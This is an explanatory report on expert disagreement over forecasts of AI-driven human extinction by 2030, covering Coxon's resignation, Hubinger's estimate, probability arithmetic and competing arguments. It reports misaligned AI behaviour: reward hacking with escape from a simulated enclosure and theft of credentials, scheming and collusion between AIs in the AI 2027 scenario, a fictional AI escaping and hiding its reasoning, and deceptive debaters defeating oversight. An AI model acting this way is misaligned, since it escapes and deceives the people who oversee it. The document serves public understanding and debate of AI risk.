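# Expert disagreement over predictions of human extinction from AI by 2030

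## The claim and what it means

People have argued since the 1990s, at first on online forums, about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no date, but in September 2026 a departing Anthropic researcher gave one, the end of the decade. Other experts have since called his claim absurd, unprovable or overdue. Some of them were responding to things he never said, so his words and those of the colleague who backed him come first.

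### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code before developers tune its behaviour. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and denied that this was a marketing stunt. He also said that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press admit to fear in private. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced most of the thread.

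Much of the thread was about conduct rather than dates. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He was fairly hopeful that the companies could coordinate, though he thought it might take a temporary ban on improving what the models can do.

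Evan Hubinger replied within hours. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to get AI systems to behave as people intend. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to have one.

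In a follow-up post, Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low and that his worry is superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. The 10% estimate is his own, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stressed that Anthropic has not officially assigned any such probability. The company declined to comment on the posts, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. In a risk assessment the month before, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing automated research as low, but said it was less confident of this than it used to be.

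Safety researchers had quit AI companies with warnings before. Fortune (2026) counted at least five such exits or mass statements since 2023, including this one. But Coxon's post had passed 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nathan Lambert's *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) attributed the greater attention to timing, since OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, earlier in the summer, and people outside the industry had started to pay attention. Fortune pointed to Hubinger, a current team leader who publicly confirmed the claim and put a figure on it. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence for or against the claim itself.

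Coxon then gave a television interview to CNN's Anderson Cooper. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who attacked the interview in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, summarised Coxon as saying that the human species might not be here in five years. Coxon also told Cooper, in a less widely reported remark, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He said present models might hack into things and damage infrastructure, but are not clever enough to outsmart people on the scale that extinction would take. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported that remark and a more urgent one to the *Wall Street Journal*, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

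### How ten years became 2030

Coxon and Hubinger meant different things by "decade". Coxon meant the 2020s, which strictly end in December 2029. Most of the press took him to mean 2030, though, and the later date is the more generous reading, so in this report "by 2030" means by 31 December 2030. Hubinger's "next decade" is the ten years from the day he posted, ending in September 2036. Because he quoted Coxon's sentence, agreed with it, and then gave a number, a hurried reader could easily apply that number to Coxon's date.

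Many news reports confused the next decade, the period in Hubinger's forecast, with the years to 2030. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, got both the period and the speaker wrong, although Chen's own summary gave Hubinger's figure correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) had "within the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the bullet points above it. A columnist in The Irish Times credited a "whistleblower" at Anthropic with a forecast of more than 10% by the next football World Cup, and concluded that the odds of humans still existing in 2030 were almost 90%. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower", and Hubinger, who gave the number, hasn't left Anthropic. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla* made the opposite mistake, paraphrasing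 Coxon's end of the decade as "within ten years". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* was among those that kept the right period in the headline.

By the end of that week at least four different claims were going around under the same few words:

- People who build AI believe that it could kill everyone.
- AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
- The chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is above 10%.
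- AI will kill everyone.

Coxon was in a good position to make the claim about belief. Marcus thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, but he accepts that someone who spent three years inside the two companies can testify to what is common thinking there, if presumably not universal. Hubinger's reply supports the claim, as does a post by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior people tend to be more worried. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the messaging might be marketing, with both companies heading for the stock market. That is less plausible in Coxon's case, since he told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares vested, but it could still be true of others.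 Marcus's complaint is that technical staff at AI companies have no special knowledge of how the rest of the world works, so they could be honest about what they believe and still be wrong.

Taken literally, the claim that AI *could* cause human extinction by the end of the decade is weak, because "could" is true of anything with a chance above zero. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can make the claim as truthfully as someone who puts it at one in two. Coxon's thread gave no probability for his date, and Hubinger's probability was for a different date, so neither of them forecast "10% by 2030".

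Coxon has not flatly predicted extinction. When an interviewer for the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* raised the word "doomer", the usual label for those most alarmed about AI, he accepted it only if it means someone who thinks we are going to die *if we don't change what we're doing*. Hubinger's figure, read literally, also allows for survival being the more likely outcome. Someone can therefore agree with Marcus's title, that AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030, and still think the risk is far too high to accept.

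### The words in the dispute

Extinction means the death of every human being. Researchers who survey forecasters often also ask about an "AI catastrophe" that kills a tenth of the world's population. Such an event would kill some 800 million people and leave more than seven billion alive. The two get very different odds (2.1% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction by the end of the century in one study that The Irish Times cites), so an estimate for one can't be used for the other.

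The term *existential catastrophe* is broader still. It covers extinction as well as any permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, including futures in which billions of people live under arrangements they can't change. Marks's "similarly bad outcomes" presumably includes such cases, so his post supports the extinction claim somewhat less than it first appears to. Coxon's remark about things being out of control by the end of 2027 is also weaker support than it seems, because losing control might lead to everyone's death but is a separate event that could come years earlier.

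People in the field often ask each other for their *p(doom)*, the probability they give to AI causing extinction or some similar disaster. They often answer without giving a date or defining doom. Two people can both say 20% when one means extinction within ten years and the other means any permanent loss of control, ever. Hubinger's post is unusually clear on both points because it names the event and the period. But it gives no upper bound, so ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

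*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. Definitions vary enough that experts can disagree over whether a given system is AGI. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Hubinger's worry is about superintelligence. Someone can expect AGI in 2028 without expecting superintelligence to follow soon, or at all.

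The usual reason for thinking it would follow quickly is *recursive self-improvement*. AI does the research that produces better AI, which does the next round faster, and so on, until progress no longer depends on how fast human researchers can work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* described recursive self-improvement as hypothetical and gave it as Coxon's motive for leaving. Some insiders think it is getting close. Financial Express reported that two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

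The last is *misalignment*, which is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. It doesn't require hatred or any other feeling. Financial Express describes a controlled test of a model trained where it could exploit weaknesses in its reward system (the scoring that steers a model's learning). The model broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole credentials while trying to complete its assigned task. The extinction worry is a much larger version of this, in which an AI treats getting rid of people as a step towards another goal.

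### From a ten-year risk to a 2030 risk

How much of Hubinger's 10% would fall before the end of 2030? Start with the simplest assumption, that the figure is exactly 10% and the danger is the same every year. The yearly risk then comes out slightly above 1%, because each later year counts only if people have survived the earlier ones. Call it *r*. The chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself ten times, and that has to come to 90%:

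(1 − *r*)^10 = 0.90, so *r* = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

That is about 1.05% a year. From early September 2026 to the end of 2030 is roughly 4.3 years, so the risk over that stretch is:

1 − 0.90^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044

The implied risk by 2030 is therefore about 4.4%, less than half the figure in the headlines. Conversely, a 10% risk by 2030 would imply a ten-year risk of about 22% if the yearly rate stayed the same.

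An even spread of the risk over time is hard to believe. It implies about a one in 300 chance of human extinction in the last months of 2026. This contradicts Coxon's statement to CNN that there is no risk right now, and it fits poorly with Hubinger's view that present models pose little risk. If superintelligence has to exist before it can kill anyone, the yearly risk from it is zero until it arrives and jumps afterwards.

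Someone might be sure that superintelligence will arrive at the start of 2028 and also put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% over the ten years to September 2036. If the risk is constant from 2028 on, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is about 3.6%. That is slightly lower than if the risk were spread evenly over the full ten years, because none of it falls in 2026 or 2027.

But constant danger is only one guess about what happens after superintelligence arrives. This person may well think the first years are the most dangerous, since nobody will have practice controlling such a system, and since a system that has done no harm after three years is more likely to be one its makers got right. If four-fifths of the danger falls in the first three years, the risk by the end of 2030 is 8%. Someone just as sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2032 can also put the ten-year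 risk at 10%, but their figure for 2030 is zero.

Most people are unsure when superintelligence will arrive and would have to average over several dates. Someone who gave equal weight to the front-loaded 2028 scenario and the 2032 scenario would get 4%, which is close to the even-spread figure but for different reasons. Hubinger's post doesn't break the risk down by year, so getting a 2030 figure from it requires assumptions about when superintelligence will arrive and how soon afterwards the danger will peak.

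### What the date requires

For AI to kill everyone by the end of 2030 in the way that Coxon and Hubinger fear, four things have to be true together:

1. AI becomes far more capable than people, and does so within the next few years.
2. That AI acts against people, whether from misaligned aims or for some other reason.
3. It has, or can get, the means to kill every human being, including those in places that are hard to reach.
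4. Enough time is left before the end of 2030 for it to finish.

(There is a neighbouring scenario in which people use AI as a weapon of mass killing. There the hostility is human, and the second condition changes accordingly, but the demand for means and time stays.)

None of these conditions follows automatically from the one before. Marcus says of the third that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to human extinction, and that he has never seen this done well. The optimists whose views the Los Angeles Times summarizes make a related objection, that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. But the conditions aren't independent. A more capable AI would presumably find the means sooner and need less time to use them, so someone convinced of the first condition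 has some reason to raise their odds on the third and fourth. This is one reason experts who put numbers on a chain like this get such different answers.

The deadline most affects the first and fourth conditions. A superintelligence that appeared in November 2030 would meet the first and almost certainly fail the fourth. Hubinger's deadline of September 2036 allows nearly six more years for the AI to arrive and act, while the likelihood that it would turn on people at all stays about the same. Someone can therefore reject Coxon's date and still find Hubinger's figure reasonable.

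## The case that extinction could come within years

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would turn on people and win comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas. The book sets no date. An argument for extinction by 2030 also needs a forecast of when such a machine will exist, which several people have made.

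### Why a superintelligence would kill everyone

The argument begins with the claim that AI won't stall at human ability. In *The Problem*, written for MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue for this partly on the grounds that biology put limits on human intelligence that machines don't have. For instance, the birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, whereas a developer who wants a larger model can buy more chips.

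Machines are also fast. According to The Spectator's review of the book, a transistor can switch a billion times a second while a human synapse fires at most 100 times, so a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month. The comparison is crude, since a transistor switching does much less than a synapse firing, but the argument only requires that machines think much faster and better than people. They may not have to be better at everything. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay quoted by CBS News that to become very dangerous an AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities.

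Bensinger and colleagues argue that an AI system could have goals because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. A system that can bring a new drug to market has to keep working toward that aim for years, notice when a plan is failing and find another. AI companies are trying to build this ability because customers will pay for it.

However, developers don't write an AI's aims into it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Resources for Chapter 2). A model is an enormous set of numbers. In training by gradient descent, a program scores the model's output, works out which way to adjust each number to raise the score slightly, adjusts them all and repeats the process. Engineers choose the data and the scoring, and end up with numbers that produce good behaviour on the examples, but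 nobody can yet determine the model's aims from those numbers with confidence.

Many different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training. An assistant that cares about its users and one that cares only about high marks will act alike as long as the marking is reliable. They will behave differently once the mark-seeker finds a way to get the marks without doing the work. The main comparison in this argument is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but the people it produced like sugar and sex, and they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception once they were able to. Someone who had watched our ancestors for a million years would have had trouble predicting either invention. Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can look for bad behaviour and train against it. The usual reply is that this corrects only the behaviour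 they see, and that a model able to recognise a test has a reason to behave well in it whatever its aims are.

The argument that an AI with strange aims would endanger people, rather than pursue those aims somewhere out of the way, relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power, and harder if somebody can switch the AI off. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* retells the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI built to make paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. On Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares described human deaths as a side effect of this kind of expansion.

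*The Problem* calls it a fallacy to reason that, because nobody knows what the AI's aims would be, good outcomes are as likely as bad ones. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and land to grow food on, and most ways of rearranging the planet for some other purpose would destroy at least one of these. This argument is persuasive if the AI's aims are close to a random draw from all possible aims, but weaker if training on human writing and human approval pulls them towards ours, even imperfectly. People who accept the rest of the case often reject this step.

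*Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists other hopes that the book addresses, including that the AI would keep people as trading partners or would leave Earth alone because the universe is big. The authors argue that a trading partner is worth keeping only while it produces more than the resources it uses could produce otherwise. Horses were useful to people for thousands of years, but their numbers collapsed when engines became cheaper. The authors also argue that the AI might not leave Earth alone, because it would start there and because people left to themselves might build a second superintelligence to compete with it.

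The remaining premise is that the AI would win. Yudkowsky often compares the contest to chess. A beginner facing the best chess program can't predict which moves will beat him, but he can be sure he'll lose. The book gives one story of how the AI might win, about an AI called Sable that runs on 200,000 chips. Sable thinks in a language its engineers can't read, escapes, gathers human followers and pays organised criminals to work for it. Astral Codex Ten's review stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable as an example and say nobody can know what would really happen. The chess comparison has a weakness, though, because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with all the armies, factories and power stations.

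An older version of the argument tries not to rely on superintelligence. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that if AIs with roughly human abilities coordinated against us, they could come to outnumber people and hold more resources. The computers used to train one such AI could then run a great many copies of it, so the AI population could grow much faster than any human one. If Karnofsky is right, AI could be dangerous without being far more capable than people, so the danger could come sooner.

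Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic because they think engineers will get only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here they can practise only on AIs too weak to take over. The first real test of their methods will come with an AI that is strong enough, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be left to improve them.

Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, says that the thesis is unproven and depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI exists. For example, a serious accident with a weaker system might frighten governments into stopping in time. Soares's own summary is milder than the book's title. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, written in September 2026, he called the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome"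 if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI by current methods. MIRI says that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments make no aggressive policy response in the near term, but it attaches no date to that figure.

### Why the book sets no date

The omission of a date is deliberate. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones and counts when dangerous AI will arrive among the hard ones. Its example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who worked out the nuclear chain reaction. He correctly warned the US government about atomic weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. It says superhuman AI may take another ten years, or a breakthrough may come tomorrow.

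They do think the uncertainty should worry people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate for the first truly general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusual accuracy, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. These are good reasons to distrust a confident "not for decades", but they aren't evidence for 2030 in particular, since forecasters who underestimated progress for three years can overcorrect.

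In August 2025, Bensinger and colleagues wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. The following month, Soares told NPR that time was running out (Michigan Public, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, 2025). Neither statement is a forecast, because someone who won't rule out such AI by 2027 may still think 2040 more likely.

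### AI 2027 and its ending in 2030

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, sets out a timeline almost month by month. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around AGI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival a few months behind.

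In the story, OpenBrain automates coding first, because so much of AI research is coding and faster research will keep it ahead. By early 2026, its AI has made progress on algorithms 50% faster. In March 2027 it runs hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI that codes better than any of its engineers, and research goes about four times as fast as it would with people alone. The speedup is far smaller than the number of copies because experiments still need scarce computing power. By September 2027 a successor called Agent-4 is doing the research itself at around fifty times the human pace, or roughly a year's progress every week. Most of the case for an early date depends on this recursive self-improvement.

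In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded successful research and the appearance of honesty, and it has come to prioritize its own work over OpenBrain's rules. It is also designing its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself. Researchers find signs of this, and somebody leaks them to the press. With the Chinese company close behind, a small committee from OpenBrain and the government has to decide whether to take Agent-4 off its work or apply quick fixes and continue.

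In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is far more intelligent than any person and extremely persuasive. During 2028, officials and generals come to depend on its advice. The United States and China rapidly build robot factories because each fears the other. Their AIs, neither of them loyal to its makers, then make a secret bargain and present it to people as a peace treaty enforced by a jointly designed AI. By 2030 the robot economy can run without human workers, and people are in the way of more factories and solar panels. In the middle of that year, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, the method CNA also singles out from the scenario, and uses drones to find the survivors.

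AI 2027 describes its goal as predictive accuracy. It says the story was written one period at a time, by asking what would most plausibly come next, without aiming for a particular ending. It warns that its uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, and it doesn't give a probability that humanity dies in 2030. It also includes a "slowdown" ending that starts from nearly the same point, in which the committee takes Agent-4 off its work, researchers build AIs whose reasoning they can follow, and humanity survives. A human decision in late 2027 separates the two endings, so the scenario doesn't present extinction as the inevitable result of fast progress.

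The year in the title was less firm than many readers assumed. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI in their forecasts, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who did most to popularise a 2030 ending, had a median of 2028 at publication. In the story, a little over three years pass between the superhuman coder and the killing. If everything began a year later and took as long, people would die in mid-2031, just too late for a prediction of extinction by 2030.

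A detailed story is also less likely than any one of its parts. Suppose the race ending requires six things to happen, such as automated research by 2027, a misaligned Agent-4 and a committee that votes to continue. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 26%. The total risk could be higher, because AI could also kill everyone in a way that Kokotajlo and his colleagues didn't describe. But the scenario's vivid detail doesn't make it probable. Kokotajlo did give a high probability for a broader event when he told the *New York Times* in 2024 that there was a 70% chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, though he didn't say when.

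### Jurkovic's coin flip

Nikola Jurkovic, who works on the technical staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for severe dangers, attached both a number and a date to his warning. On 26 November 2026, Thanksgiving Day in the United States, he posted an open letter to his family and friends on X, according to A1.ro's *Un cercetător avertizează că 2027 ar putea aduce o criză mai gravă*. He wrote that it was the first Thanksgiving when he wasn't sure they would live to see the next.

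His reasoning resembles that of *AI 2027*. According to InKhabar's *2027 में Covid से बड़ी तबाही!*, he expects that without strict global rules, AI will start to improve itself and may overtake the smartest people as early as the beginning of 2027. It might then pursue goals that conflict with human survival. He also fears that AI could break into critical infrastructure, that people could use it to make biological weapons, and that leaders could hand too much power to machines. AI systems had hacked several companies that year, and he thought the next year's damage could include many deaths. He advised his family to keep some cash and two weeks of food and water at home.

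According to InKhabar, the researcher in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) compared the chance that humanity is wiped out or weakened before the end of 2030 to a coin flip, assuming no major slowdown in AI. The headline omits both the slowdown condition and the word "weakened". That word is probably a translation of "disempowered", the field's usual term for people losing control of their future while remaining alive, so the estimate covers existential catastrophe in general rather than extinction alone.

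An unconditional forecast of extinction also requires estimates of how likely a slowdown is and what share of the bad outcomes would be extinction. Jurkovic's reported figures include neither. Someone might accept his 50% estimate, put the chance of a slowdown that removes the danger until 2031 at 20%, and think that half of the bad outcomes would be extinction. Their chance of human extinction by 2030 would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, which is still enormous. Other guesses could give 5% or 45%.

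He also gave a 5 to 20% chance that his family and friends won't get to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. If this refers to the same kind of catastrophe and also assumes no slowdown, the two estimates imply a yearly risk of between 15 and 19% from 2028 to 2030, so most of the risk he sees would come after 2027. These are his own estimates, as Sakshi Post's *AI's Rapid Growth Raises Fears Over Jobs, Safety and Humanity's Future* points out, and they are not measurements, even though he works at METR.

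### Irving's fifty per cent

Seven weeks earlier, Geoffrey Irving had also estimated a chance of about 50% that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, in a TIME essay titled *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution, which does research on aligning superintelligence.

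Irving's 50% is for extinction, a narrower event than Jurkovic's, but it has no deadline. He wrote that our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, so a decision in 2029 could make extinction inevitable even if the deaths came in the 2040s. He said he wasn't claiming precision. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports his explanation that a few years ago he had settled on a range of 10 to 90%, felt unable to narrow it, and decided that the honest course was to take the middle. He doesn't expect to leave that range until humanity has either survived or not. His 50% mainly reflects how little anyone knows, so a few impressive or well-behaved new models won't change it much.

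He has specific reasons for thinking that the risk is nowhere near zero. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026) summarises the four skills he thinks an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AIs. He argues that these are very close to the skills companies deliberately train for. He made the same point about instrumental convergence on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he said that planning means finding intermediate goals that serve a long-term one, and that power is useful for so many long-term goals that a good planner will tend to find it.

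The interviewer asked Irving about an argument from Rohin Shah, a former DeepMind colleague. Shah's argument is that models won't learn to attempt world takeover because companies train them on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for a takeover to be useful. Irving called this completely wrong because it confuses the length of the plan with the length of its parts. A model might outline a plan that takes years, then carry it out in pieces that each take less than a week. If it is good enough at correcting its own errors, skill on week-long tasks could be all it needs. Short training tasks therefore don't guarantee safety, though Irving said it was unclear whether a model would try to carry out such a plan.

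He also thinks the good behaviour of today's models may not carry over to superhuman ones. Around 2022 he worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team then taught it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. Later models are better at applying what they learn in one domain to another, but Irving thinks developers are relying too heavily on that.

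Checking a superhuman model's work may be harder still. One proposal is to have two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest side will expose the other's mistakes. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems. The dishonest debater could win by building an argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw, then challenging the opponent to point it out. Irving says that nobody has a good solution. He does see some hope because training seems to shape models along a few broad lines of character, so good behaviour might spread as well as bad.

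Irving is much less definite about timing than Jurkovic. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, summarises his view as superintelligence possibly within two to three years, though Irving readily allows that it could take ten to twenty and hopes that it will. His largest doubt is whether AI will stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding, than at tasks that need judgement. He expects people to be arguing about timelines even a week before someone trains a superintelligence, which is why he wants to slow down now.

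### Hinton and Amodei

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives a lower estimate and is even less confident in it. Speaking on BBC Newsnight in the week of Coxon's resignation, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Like Hubinger's estimate, this one covers extinction by September 2036. Hinton has also told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

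He may have grown more worried. 24sata's *Umjetna inteligencija predviđa budućnost. Dio scenarija je jako uznemirujuć* gives his earlier estimate as 10 to 20% over three decades. Spread evenly, that would be about 3.5 to 7% in the first ten years, less than the 10% he now finds reasonable. But he would probably object to reading much into the difference, since both numbers are wild guesses. His reason stayed the same. People have never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves, and apart from a baby and its mother, he can think of almost no case in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one.

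Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". This figure often appears next to Hinton's, but it measures something different, since it could include a lasting dictatorship or a catastrophe that most people survive, as well as extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites it, from an interview the year before, as evidence that leading figures had long shared Hubinger's position. Axios elsewhere gives his range as 10 to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". He attached no date to either estimate. We therefore can't infer from them what he thinks the chance of extinction by 2030 is, except that it can't sensibly be higher than 25%.

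Amodei does expect dangerous abilities soon. *The Problem* quotes him telling the journalist Ezra Klein that models needing the fourth of Anthropic's safety levels, which it reserves for systems far more dangerous than those of the time, could come between 2025 and 2028. He is more hopeful than Irving about what happens next. Irving traces the difference back to 2018 or 2019, when they sketched it on blackboards at OpenAI. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew, while Irving expected a sudden change somewhere above human level, where none of the training examples would apply. Neither has yet been able to test his view on a superhuman model.

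### The argument from precaution

Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, along with Amodei and the other company heads, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, whose only request was that reducing the risk be "a global priority". Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023) reported that technology leaders were warning that nobody knew the full extent of the harms. Signatories of the statement did not have to give a probability, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people expect extinction by 2030.

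Bengio has made the fullest case of this kind. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton, and he chairs the International AI Safety Report. He has compared the current path to "playing Russian roulette with humanity", and in October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. According to *International Business Times*, he worries most about AI that acts on its own instead of just answering questions. He once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now thinks it might take only a few years. He says people had decades to respond to climate change and may not have that long with AI. He doesn't claim that present systems could cause extinction, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they can't cause humanity to lose control.

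In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This figure is the same whether the deaths would come in 2030 or 2050, but an earlier date would leave less time to do the work.

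## The case that extinction by 2030 is not a realistic prospect

Gowers's calculation matters only if there is a real chance of extinction to reduce. Many experts think there is almost no chance of it by 2030, for different reasons. Gary Marcus says nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the warnings depend on a mistaken idea of intelligence, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even great inventions change the world slowly. These arguments are independent, so a good answer to Pinker's may not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's.

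### Marcus and the missing step

Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, but he did not sign the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). In an interview carried by Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he said, "Extinction? I don't know," though he did think AI could help to start a nuclear war. He imagined people using AI to manipulate markets, Americans wrongly blaming Russia, and the quarrel escalating.

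By September 2026 Marcus was firmer, at least about the date. In his reply to Coxon's television interview, he accepts much of what Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. He also says that the safety research funded by the people most worried about extinction has not produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem, which is close to the book's claim that nobody knows how to make such a machine safe.

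He rejects the idea that machines are trying to take over, or will any time soon, and says superintelligence doesn't exist yet. But his main objection is still that the last step, from a hostile superintelligence to the death of every human being, is unexplained, and he maintains this even assuming nobody manages to unplug the machines.

Marcus considers the book the best attempt at one. He reviewed it for the *Times Literary Supplement* in 2025 and says he took its details far more seriously than the *New York Times* did. He likes its call to take the risks of AI seriously, but he finds its account of the killing weak and unconvincing. He complains that people who predict extinction are in effect predicting the largest war ever fought, yet they underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works. Military history gives him some support. The United States had far better weapons than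 the Taliban but left Afghanistan after twenty years without defeating them, and killing every member of the other side is much harder than defeating it.

Yudkowsky's comparison with chess is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed account of how extinction would happen as proof of safety. But it supports a forecast that people would lose to an AI much more than a forecast that everyone would die, and it gives almost no support to a forecast that they would die before 2031. A chess game ends at checkmate, often with many of the loser's pieces still on the board. An AI could similarly win by taking control of everything that matters while leaving billions of people alive.

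### Pinker on what intelligence is

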